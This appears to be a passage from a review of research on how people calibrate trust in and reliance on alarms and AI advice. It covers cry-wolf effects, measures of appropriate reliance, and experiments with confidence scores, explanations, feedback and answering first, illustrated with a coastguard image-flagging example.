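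The evidence that misses do not reduce compliance is stronger than the evidence that false alarms reduce reliance. Neither finding means that designers should always prefer misses to false alarms. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* concludes that false alarms harm performance more, but none of the 40 failures in that study put anyone in danger. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that a false alarm on a train might cause only unnecessary braking and a delay, so people may consider failing to detect a person the greater problem.

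The distinction also matters for AI systems that recommend a choice. Elder et al. (2022), in *Knowing When to Pass*, asked people to decide whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, and their pay depended on the results. Some got recommendations from a more reliable AI system, some from a less reliable one, and some got none. Following advice to bet counted as compliance, and following advice not to bet counted as reliance. The more reliable system increased reliance but not compliance, a difference that a single measure of how often people followed the AI would have hidden. The payment scheme encouraged risk, so the advice was mainly useful for deciding when not to bet.

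### The cry-wolf effect

After many false alarms, people respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Ignoring alarms can be the best available choice, even though it sounds like a failure of trust.

Manzey and colleagues studied the effect in four experiments with 256 participants, who ran a simulated chemical plant while doing mental arithmetic. An alarm classified containers of the finished product as good or faulty, and participants decided whether to send each one back for reworking. In the first experiment, they had no way to check the alarm. The group whose alarm had a PPV of 0.10 eventually responded to only about 16% of alarms, while the groups with a PPV of 0.70 or 0.90 responded to almost all. Of the 35 participants whose alarm had a PPV of 0.50 or lower, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten.

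The scoring made this sensible, since participants lost two points for a wrong decision, whether it was a miss or a false alarm. With a PPV of 0.30, someone who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 30% of alarms, to match the PPV, is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Even so, another 16 of the 35 participants responded to some alarms and ignored others. Manzey and colleagues think these participants were reluctant to simply ignore an alarm. In a real plant, where a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm, they might have been right to respond to every alarm.

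In the second experiment, participants could look at data that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Most participants checked nearly every alarm even when nine in ten were false, and nobody ignored nearly all of them. Participants handled 98% of alarms correctly when the PPV was 0.10, because they checked, but only 87% when it was 0.90, because they often complied without checking. Checking left less time for arithmetic, and participants with a PPV of 0.50 or lower completed about 61 tasks on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

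Making each check take almost twice as long had little effect on how participants responded to alarms, but adding a third task had a larger one. With the extra workload, participants whose alarms had a PPV of 0.10 ignored most of them, and those whose alarms had a PPV of 0.70 or 0.90 complied with most of them without checking. At a PPV of 0.30, checking was still the most common response.

A coastguard that wants officers to take flags seriously could therefore make the original image quick to open and reduce their other work, as well as trying to improve their trust. The benefit would probably be smaller than in the laboratory, where participants' checks always gave the right answer. An officer may open a photograph and still not know whether the smudge is a boat.

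### Whether trust explains the response

In Lee and See's account, false alarms reduce trust, and lower trust reduces compliance. Statisticians call this mediation. Alternatively, people may respond directly to what they know about an alarm's accuracy, with trust having little influence on what they do.

In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (2010), Wiczorek and Manzey compared the two explanations. The 56 participants, apparently the same people as in the first chemical plant experiment, used alarms with five levels of PPV and had no way to check them. After a practice session, they estimated how often the alarm had been right and rated their trust in it.

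The estimated positive predictive value correlated strongly with how often people responded to alarms (0.65), but only weakly with trust (0.30). Trust correlated with responses at 0.35. In a standard mediation calculation using these correlations, trust accounts for only about 0.05 of the 0.65. Wiczorek and Manzey's own analysis found no mediation, and they concluded that participants were working out which strategy would give the best results.

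Reported trust was lowest at a PPV of 0.50 and higher at both extremes, so participants whose alarms were nearly always false reported more trust than those whose alarms were false half the time. They seem to have been rating how predictable the alarms were rather than how likely they were to be right. A better measure of trust might have shown that it played a larger part.

*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2017) used a more detailed measure of trust, which covered the system's performance, process and purpose, the three kinds of information that Lee and See distinguish. The 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft with an alarm that was right 60% or 90% of the time. The alarm's errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. Half of the participants did a high-risk version of the task.

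Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence favoured no mediation for the effect of misses on reliance. Chancey and colleagues had proposed that trust matters only when a person faces a noticeable choice and something is at risk. An alert gives the officer a choice between responding and carrying on, whereas silence presents no such choice, so the officer may keep relying on it without deciding to.

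The effect of risk fits this explanation. Chancey's 2016 dissertation on the same study, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, reports that individual aspects of trust linked false alarms to people's responses only in the high-risk groups. Low risk may also be why Wiczorek and Manzey found no mediation, since their participants risked only points and a small bonus. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, so comparing them cannot settle whether risk was the reason. Chancey's 2013 thesis, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, notes that several earlier studies had also failed to find mediation when they accounted for whether trust changed before behaviour did.

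Research on AI advice offers some evidence of a stronger link between trust and behaviour. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) examined cases where people had first disagreed with an AI system. Those who had just reported low trust were more likely to reject good advice (correlations of −0.74 to −0.90), and those who had reported high trust were more likely to accept bad advice (0.50 to 0.78). These correlations look much stronger than Wiczorek and Manzey's, but they were calculated from averages for each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between people. They also don't show whether trust caused the behaviour or the system's recent record caused both.

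Adjusting trust seems worthwhile when people must decide how to respond to an alert and a mistake would be serious. When people can't check an alarm and little is at stake, telling them what share of alarms are correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV) may work as well as adjusting their trust. Adjusting trust is least promising when people rely too much on the absence of an alarm, because the best evidence suggests that misses do not affect reliance by changing trust.

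Organisations can instead set rules that apply whatever the operator's level of trust. Manzey and colleagues recommend binding orders to respond to every alert when a miss would be much worse than a false alarm and nobody can check the alarm. Airline pilots already have such orders for collision warnings. If relying on an alarm's silence may be unsafe, Manzey and colleagues also recommend that operators monitor the raw data repeatedly. On the *Royal Majesty*, comparing the GPS position with Loran-C at every hourly plot could have exposed the error, however much the officers trusted the GPS.

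## How appropriate reliance is measured

Adjusting an officer's trust is worthwhile only if it improves how the officer uses the system, so researchers need a way to tell good use from bad. Most studies compare what people did with what turned out to be correct. Researchers can't just count how often the officer accepts the system's answer, because accepting may be right for one photograph and wrong for the next.

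### Judging reliance by the outcome

Under the most common definition, people rely appropriately on an AI system if they follow its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

However, the officer has to decide before anyone knows which answer is right. In the crowded anchorage of the earlier example, 89% of the system's flags were true (its PPV). If the officer can't make out the object and both kinds of error are equally bad, accepting the flag is the best decision. The common definition still counts that decision as overreliance whenever the flag turns out to be false, which is about one time in nine.

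*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the definition can also lead to contradictory conclusions. Suppose an officer sorts 100 images with the help of a system that gets 90 right. The officer follows the system on 84 of those 90 and on 9 of the 10 it gets wrong, so 85 final answers are right. Nine of the 15 errors are overreliance and six are underreliance, which suggests that the officer should be more sceptical. But an officer who accepted every answer would have got 90 right. The paper points to several experiments in which people did worse than the AI system alone, even though most of their losses seemed to come from following bad advice.

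The definition also treats all errors alike, even though wrongly following the system is a much smaller mistake when the officer and the system are about equally likely to be right than when the officer's judgement is far better.

### Comparing answers before and after advice

A different problem is that people often agree with the system without relying on it. An officer who has already spotted a boat gains nothing from the system's flag, but the common definition counts the agreement as appropriate reliance. In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that leave such cases out. Participants answer, see the AI system's advice, and then answer again. The measures include only cases where either the first answer or the advice was correct, but not both.

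Relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to the correct advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

Relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps the correct answer / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Suppose the officer sorts 200 images in this way:

| Officer's first answer | System's advice | Images | Right after advice |
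|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **200** | **159** |

Relative AI reliance is 24/40, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 15/20, or 75%. By the common definition, the officer instead looks seriously overreliant, having agreed with 144 of the system's 160 correct answers (90%) but rejected only 15 of its 40 wrong ones (38%). Most of that agreement was coincidence, because the officer had already reached the right answer in 120 cases and made the same mistake as the system in 20. In the other 60 cases, where advice could make a difference, the officer was more likely to refuse good advice than to accept bad advice.

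The table also shows why the officer and the system together do no better than the system alone, which gets 160 images right. The officer corrected 15 of the system's errors but rejected its advice in 16 cases where it was right. If the officer had accepted correct advice in two more cases, the pair would have done better than either the officer (140) or the system alone.

Researchers need both measures, because someone who switches to the AI's answer at every disagreement scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was 0.3% to 32.9% higher with explanations that included examples than with explanations based only on the features the AI system had used. Relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. The ranges are wide,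 but people who saw examples seem to have been more willing to accept both correct and incorrect advice, which a single accuracy score could have hidden.

Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice changes the task. People who have committed to an answer may think harder about the problem, or be reluctant to back down. Their first answer also doesn't always show what they would have done without the system. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients before and after AI advice, and noticed that repeated contact with the AI could influence even the answers people gave before seeing its advice.

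The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers 22 studies, which define appropriate reliance in three different ways. Ten used the common definition, and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two used an approach that Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023, which classifies reliance by whether the technology's influence helps or harms the decision. The same behaviour can therefore have different names. If the officer starts with a wrong answer and switches to the system's correct one, this is appropriate reliance under the common definition, "correct AI reliance" for Schemmer and colleagues, and "beneficial over-reliance" for Cabitza and colleagues. A reader who compares rates of overreliance across studies may be comparing good decisions with bad ones.

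### Separating how much people rely from when they rely

Schemmer and colleagues' measures still judge each decision by its outcome. In the table above, the system was right in 40 of the 60 cases where it and the officer disagreed. If nothing in the images showed which of them was right, the officer should have accepted the system's answer every time, even though this would have reduced relative self-reliance to zero.

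Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same choice. This decision-maker sees the image, the person's own answer and the system's answer, and knows how likely each answer is to be right in a case of that kind, but does not know which one is right. The framework has five quantities:

- The **reliance level** is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer.
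- The **rational baseline** is the score from always using the system's answers or always using the person's own, whichever is better.
- The **rational benchmark** is the ideal decision-maker's expected score. The ideal decision-maker's reliance level is the appropriate one.
- **Reliance loss** is what people lose by following the system too often or too rarely.
- **Discrimination loss** is what they lose by following it in the wrong cases.

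Guo and colleagues separate the two losses by calculating the best score anyone could achieve at the observed reliance level. This is the score of someone who follows the system as often as the real person did, but always in the most promising cases.

Suppose the officer and the system each sort the same 1,000 images and get 750 right. They agree on 600 images and are right about 550 of these. They disagree on the other 400, half of which show calm water and half breaking waves. Nothing else in the images helps show who is right.

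| Disagreements | Images | System right | Ideal decision-maker follows system | Officer follows system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm water | 200 | 150 | 200 | 120 |
| Breaking waves | 200 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| **Total** | **400** | **200** | **200 (50%)** | **220 (55%)** |

The baseline is 0.75, since the officer and the system do equally well alone. The ideal decision-maker follows the system in calm water and the officer in breaking waves, and gets 550 + 150 + 150 = 850 images right, so the benchmark is 0.85. The possible gain from combining the two is therefore 0.10.

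The officer follows the system in 220 disagreements, 20 more than the ideal, and does so almost as often in breaking waves as in calm water. If the officer picks at random within each group, the expected score is 0.76. The highest possible score for following the system 220 times is 0.84, which would require following it in all 200 calm-water cases and only 20 of the others.

Reliance loss = (0.85 − 0.84) / 0.10 = 10%

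Discrimination loss = (0.84 − 0.76) / 0.10 = 80%

The officer achieves only the remaining 10% of the possible gain. The officer relied on the system nearly the right amount but chose the cases poorly. Persuading the officer to trust the system a little less would recover at most a tenth of the possible gain. Teaching the officer that the system does badly in breaking waves could recover much more. In Lee and See's terms, the officer's trust needs better resolution.

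A simple score for appropriate reliance can rise just because people follow advice more often, as long as the advice is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall score by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell correct advice from incorrect.

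### What the framework found in earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI system about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations brought no further improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the system too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI system more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

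In another experiment, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI system was so much better at this than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from their answers. The participants' failure to beat the system is therefore weak evidence about how well they relied on it.

In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI system's, while others saw the AI system's prediction along with the question. People who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This is further evidence that collecting a first answer, as Schemmer and colleagues' measures require, can change reliance.

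The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. If no two reviews are alike, a researcher cannot easily work out how often an AI system is right about reviews of a given kind. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treated the experimental data as the whole truth, so their ideal decision-maker in effect knew the answers. This makes the benchmark too high and brings back some of the hindsight they object to in the common definition. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which gives a more cautious estimate, and reached the same conclusions.

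The framework also assumes that people choose between their own answer and the system's. It would not fit a case where an officer estimates that a boat has drifted four miles, gets an estimate of eight from the system and settles on six. More generally, it requires a fixed decision problem with an agreed way to score the result, and later critics of calibration have questioned that condition.

A gap between people and the benchmark may also reflect missing information rather than bias. The ideal decision-maker knows how reliable the system is in each kind of case, but experimenters often do not tell participants this. Jessica Hullman, a co-author of the framework, and her colleagues argued in 2025 that many decision experiments are underspecified in this way, and that researchers can attribute poor decisions to bias only if they gave participants the information a rational person would need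 to find the best decision. If nobody told the officer that the system struggles in breaking waves, and the officer had no chance to learn it, the 80% loss in the example reflects the officer's training more than the officer's judgment.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

Many studies ask people how much they trust the system instead of measuring reliance. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on appropriate trust from 2012 to mid-2022. About 40% measured it through people's own reports, 26% through behaviour and 20% through both. The rest were theoretical.

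The papers also measured different things. Some defined appropriate trust as a match between how well people think a system performs and how well it does. One defined it as the share of tasks where people used the model's prediction when it was correct and did not when it was wrong, which amounts to the accuracy of their final decisions. Another, on the related idea of "justified trust", tested whether people could predict the model's output. Someone could satisfy one definition and fail another, like the officer in the earlier example who was right about the system's average accuracy but still used it badly.

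Mehrotra and colleagues define appropriate trust as a belief about a system's trustworthiness that equals its actual trustworthiness. This is hard to check with a questionnaire because there is no obvious way to compare a trust rating of five out of seven with an accuracy of 80%. So researchers often vary the system's reliability and check whether ratings rise and fall with it. One study gave people systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. But ratings can move in the right direction and still be wrong, for example if people give a nearly perfect system a low rating and a perfect one a rating only slightly higher.

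Questionnaires can match behaviour more closely if they ask about reliance specifically. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system were also more likely to follow its recommendations (a correlation of 0.425). Self-reported reliance explained only 18% of the variation, though this was more than the 5.8% that trust explained in the study of dermatologists.

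Workload and the other influences in Lee and See's 2004 model account for part of the gap between reported trust and reliance. Min Hun Lee (2026), a different Lee, adds in *From Accuracy to Readiness* that people who report low trust may follow a system's recommendations because their organisation expects it. Others report high trust but ignore the advice in critical cases. When trust is measured also matters. An officer may make hundreds of decisions in a night, but a questionnaire at the end of the shift produces one overall rating. About a third of the user studies in Mehrotra and colleagues' review measured trust only once.

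Laboratory conditions may add to the mismatch, because participants often have little to lose. When nothing is at stake, people can praise or follow a system without having to trust it. About 78% of the user studies in the review included some element of risk, but this usually meant losing points or a bonus. Only one used an inherently dangerous task, taking apart vehicle batteries.

Researchers should look at officers' decisions to find out whether they use the flags well. Questionnaires are more useful for finding out why officers made those decisions, particularly if the coastguard wants to know whether training or a lighter workload would help.

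### Measuring safety and learning

Most measures of appropriate reliance assess isolated decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that studies rarely track how reliance changes as people gain experience or as a system's performance changes. Of the 22 studies, 13 measured overreliance as such, but only eight measured underreliance. Twenty recruited novices. Most of the measures are designed for a choice between accepting and rejecting an answer that is definitely right or wrong, which does not fit much of what generative AI produces. For example, an officer who asks a language model to draft a search plan may keep half of it and rewrite the rest.

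Min Hun Lee proposes a broader set of measures that organisations could calculate from a system's usage records. They cover decision quality, how people used the AI system, what went wrong and what changed over time. Several are simple counts. In the 200-image example, the officer changed 24 answers from wrong to right after seeing the advice and 5 from right to wrong. In 21 cases, the final answer was wrong even though either the officer or the system had initially been right. The last count depends on hindsight, and Lee treats zero such errors as an upper limit rather than a realistic target.

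The safety measures track signs of trouble that accuracy does not reveal, including near misses, breaches of the organisation's own rules for using the system, and how often people refer a decision to someone else or undo a change. For the coastguard, a warning sign might be officers who regularly skip a required second look at unflagged images. Accuracy could stay high for months before this habit led to a death. These measures reflect more of the organisation's part in reliance, but they do not cover cooperation, such as whether an officer gives up a drone that the neighbouring station needs more.

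The learning measures test whether good use lasts. One is the reliance slope, or how much more often people accept the system's answer when it is right than when it is wrong. In the 200-image example, it is 90% minus 62.5%, or 27.5 percentage points. A coastguard could calculate it each month, and again after a software update, to see whether officers had noticed changes in the system's weaknesses. Lee also suggests checking what people do after they see the system fail. An officer might reject one false flag and carry on as before, or become more careful with every similar image.

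von Felten and colleagues' experiment shows why such changes matter. Their participants chose between a cold, influenza and dengue fever with advice from two AI models. The developers had trained one on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. The unbalanced model disrupted people's ability to adjust their reliance, while with the balanced model their reliance became more appropriate over time. A single average over all the trials would have hidden that improvement.

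Lee presents the proposal as a starting point that still needs testing in different fields. One practical obstacle is that organisations often don't learn the right answer until much later, if at all. Lee suggests checking a sample of cases, or using indirect signs such as how often people and the system disagree. Disagreement is a poor substitute for the right answer when both miss the same thing. If neither the officer nor the system detects a boat in a photograph, the records will show a routine agreement, and the coastguard may learn of the mistake only if someone finds the boat.

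## Whether attempts to calibrate trust improve decisions

Suppose the coastguard's records show that an officer follows the AI system too often in breaking waves and too rarely in calm water. The coastguard could tell the officer the system's overall accuracy, show its confidence in each flag, or explain what led to the flag. It could also tell the officer afterwards which flags marked real boats, or have the officer judge each image before seeing the flag.

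Researchers have tested all five interventions. Each could change how much people say they trust a system, which advice they follow, or how often their final decision is right, but changing one of these often doesn't change the others.

### Stating how accurate the system is

An accuracy figure gives new users a better basis for trust than a guess. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) cites several experiments in which people who saw a high figure reported more trust in the system and agreed with it more often.

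Telling people how accurate an AI system is can improve their decisions without improving the calibration of their trust. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the system was right 87% of the time and people on their own were right 51% of the time. Telling people the system's accuracy made them accept more of its advice, including, as Zhang and colleagues point out, more of its wrong advice. Their decisions still improved because the system was much more accurate than they were.

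An overall figure also doesn't show the officer which flags to doubt, the same problem as in the earlier example of day and night images. Telling people about a specific weakness may work better. In the experiment reported in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 people in the UK each judged an AI system's predictions about 15 skin lesions. They saw each image with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction. Groups first read different introductions to the system, one of which showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Only this introduction reliably affected how well people's ratings of individual predictions matched the system's performance, but the introductions mattered much less than which set of 15 cases a person saw. Participants rated predictions and did not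 make diagnoses, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warning would have led to better decisions.

### Showing confidence in each case

A confidence score for each case is meant to improve what Lee and See call resolution. The officer should follow the system when its confidence is high and look harder at the image when it is low.

In one experiment, pilots made better decisions when they could see how confident an automated aid was. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator while a neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Pilots with the display estimated the aid's accuracy better, had significantly fewer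 stalls caused by icing, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, reports that the aid was 70% reliable overall and that pilots without the display made twice as many errors.

Calibration and performance both improved in this experiment, so it is not evidence that calibration is insufficient. Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives critics better evidence, and *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) cites it for that point.

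Zhang and colleagues asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in US census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how many people in ten with each characteristic earned that much. In each of 40 cases, they gave their own answer and then chose between it and the AI model's. Half of the workers also saw a confidence score, given as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people.

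Without the score, workers chose the model's answer about equally often whatever its confidence. With the score, they chose it much more often when its confidence was above 80%. This interaction between the score and the model's confidence was large by the usual conventions, accounting for about 20% of the variation in switching to the model's answer that other factors left unexplained (a partial eta squared of 0.20, calculated from the published statistics). The same pattern appeared among workers who had to decide whether to hand over a case without seeing the model's answer. But workers' final answers were no more accurate with the score than without it.

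This seems to be because the workers could add little to the model's answers. On their own they were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, and they did worse than the model at every level of confidence. When the model's confidence score was low, they relied on it less, even though their own answers were no better. A worker who accepted every answer from the model would have been right 75% of the time.

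Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage by hiding marital status from the model and telling the workers it was hidden. The model's accuracy on test data fell only from 84% to 83%. They suggest that calibration might help more when people know things the model does not. Their result shows that calibration is sometimes not enough, but not that it rarely helps. Unlike the census workers, the instructor pilots were experts who could see whether the aircraft was responding to their actions.

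Other experiments have found no effect even on trust. Price tested several displays of confidence with people choosing a prescription drug plan, and none changed trust or performance compared with no display. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, which studied the management of uncrewed vehicles, confidence information did not improve people's use of the automation, speed, workload or trust, but making the automation more transparent led people to use it more accurately. According to the paper, earlier experiments had found benefits from graded alarms when people also had a second task, perhaps because they had less time to check the advice. This explanation fits the pilots, who also had to fly the aircraft, and would fit a coastguard officer on a busy night.

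People may also overlook a display that is always there. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* reports an experiment in which participants looked for potholes with a simulated drone, either inspecting the road themselves or leaving it to the automatic system. When the weather turned bad, an indicator showed that the system's reliability had dropped sharply. Participants who had only the indicator kept relying on the system, although they would have done better themselves. Others received a prompt when they seemed to be trusting the system too much. In bad weather, all four groups with prompts were better at telling potholes from clear road, as measured by d′, but the improvement was statistically clear only for the group with a verbal prompt. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

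Confidence scores may carry very little information when a person and an AI system disagree, which is when they would be most useful. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with 16 AI agents built on language models. When players and agents disagreed, choosing between them by the agents' reported confidence worked little better than chance. Asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent wrongly answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

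Accurate confidence scores do not always lead to the best decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI model appeared more confident than it was. Overstated confidence could help if people would otherwise reject too much of a good system's advice, but it would do harm with a poor system.

### Explaining the output

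Explanations are supposed to let people judge an answer by the reasons for it. For example, an officer who learns that the system flagged an object because of a bright edge could see that the edge was foam.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with nine more workers, who saw a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the model's prediction. Zhang and colleagues expected the charts to look mixed when the model was unsure. The workers still switched to the model's answer about equally often at every level of model confidence, and their accuracy did not improve. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but in the larger experiments discussed earlier, from Bansal and colleagues and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations also did little or nothing to help people tell good advice from bad.

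The content of the explanation matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers tested nine ways of presenting this material against giving workers no help. They focused on 280 sentences for which the assistant had low confidence and its verdict was right only about 60% of the time.

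Showing just the search results and quotations was the only kind of help that significantly raised accuracy overall. When the assistant's hidden verdict was correct, workers with the quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Workers who were also shown the assistant's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was correct. But they did significantly worse than workers without help when the verdict was wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Warnings that the verdict could be incorrect did not prevent this. Showing workers two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, neither helped when the assistant was right nor hurt when it was wrong, possibly because workers ignored the arguments.

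When the researchers returned to the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice, accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all sentences. On the sentences where the assistant was unsure, quotations no longer made a detectable difference to accuracy, and workers were less accurate with the full explanation, verdict and confidence than with no help.

Gor and colleagues also found that explanations citing specific clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. However, the features that made players trust an explanation, such as quotations, were not the ones that predicted whether the agent was right, so a quotation helps only if the reader checks that it supports the answer.

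### Giving feedback on results

Feedback lets people learn from experience how good a system is. Without it, an officer who accepts a false flag may never find out.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with current chatbots. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers told participants that the adviser might not always be correct, but not that it might be arguing for an assigned answer.

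In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation with the model. On the fifth question, the model persuaded 95% of those for whom it had been right on all four earlier questions, and 61% of those for whom it had been wrong on all four. The students had therefore learned something from its record, but most of the second group still accepted its answer. The students were unsure of their own answers to this question, and chance alone would have led about 40% to switch.

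A second experiment, with 128 students, left out the feedback. The model now persuaded 90% of students after four right answers and 89% after four wrong ones. Afterwards, students rated the model with the bad record as wrong more often than the one with the good record (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale). They seem to have had some sense that it was unreliable but did not act on it.

In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The model always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students it persuaded in conversation.

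| Model's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, students relied much more on the model with the good record than on the one with the bad record. Without feedback, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Feedback changed which model students believed, but it did not make their answers to the fifth question more accurate. When the two rows are averaged, about 56% of students with feedback ended with the right answer, compared with 57% of those without it. Feedback made students less likely to be misled by the model with the bad record but more likely to be misled by the model with the good record, which was wrong on this question.

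That balance comes from the design of the experiment. Outside the laboratory, a system that has been right four times is usually more likely to be right the fifth time, so learning from its record should normally help. But the result also shows that a student who trusts an adviser because of its past answers still needs some way to notice when the present answer is wrong.

The fourth experiment compared language models with human advisers, with 386 participants recruited online. Across all questions, the model persuaded people 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. The model's rate was already 83% the first time it disagreed with someone, before it had any track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people tend to start with high trust in these systems and lose it when they see errors, rather than build it up from a low level. If so, feedback is most useful for correcting overtrust.

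Seeing more of a system's output does not replace learning whether it was right. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, people judged 15 skin lesion cases without ever seeing the correct diagnoses, and their calibration did not improve as they went.

Feedback may also fail to correct undertrust. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports an experiment in which a system was much better than its users at telling two kinds of case apart (d′ of 2.6 versus 1.79). Yet users trusted it about as much as they trusted themselves, and used it too little. Feedback on their own decisions did not lower their self-confidence, though everyone had already received some feedback in training.

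People can learn to use a system well when its mistakes hurt them immediately. In Gor and colleagues' quiz, an AI agent could answer some questions without consulting its human teammates, and a wrong answer could lose points for the whole team. Teams could silence an agent, which stopped it from doing this for the rest of the game. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by silencing agents than they would have by leaving them active. These teams achieved 79% of the largest possible gain. Their main mistake was acting too late, which they did in 73% of their decisions to silence an agent.

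The coastguard could seldom give such feedback on missed boats, but it could on flags that led to a launch, because the crew either finds a boat or doesn't.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Making people commit to an answer first is meant to get them to think about the problem themselves. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that this can reduce overreliance. Fogliato and colleagues' experiment on re-arrests, described earlier, gave a more mixed result.

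One difficulty is that people may look for support for an answer they have already given. Gor and colleagues had each quiz team agree on an answer before seeing suggestions from two AI agents. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an agent's correct one, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7% of cases. But when one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, teams missed 64.5% of their opportunities to switch. Stronger teams were particularly prone to this. Because every team answered first, the study cannot show whether they would have done better if they had seen the suggestions straight away.

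Answering first also gives limited protection against a chatbot that argues for a wrong answer. Everyone in Jones and colleagues' third experiment had already answered the final question correctly and with high confidence. On average across all conditions, the model still talked 42% of them out of the right answer in conversation. A single message that stated the wrong answer without argument persuaded only 17%. Most research on deciding first has used advice closer to the single message, so its results may be too optimistic for people who consult a language model.

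### When people and AI do better together

An intervention may make people more accurate, but if the system alone still outperforms the officer and the system together, the coastguard would do better to use the system alone. Researchers use the term "complementary performance" for cases where a human-AI team outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, as Jain and colleagues summarise it, found that people and AI systems together often do worse than the better of the two alone, so nobody should assume that a team will outperform both. Gains were more likely when people alone outperformed the AI system, or when the system handled only part of a task. Neither condition held in Zhang and colleagues' census task. As AI systems improve, people will outperform them at fewer tasks, and such gains will become harder to find.

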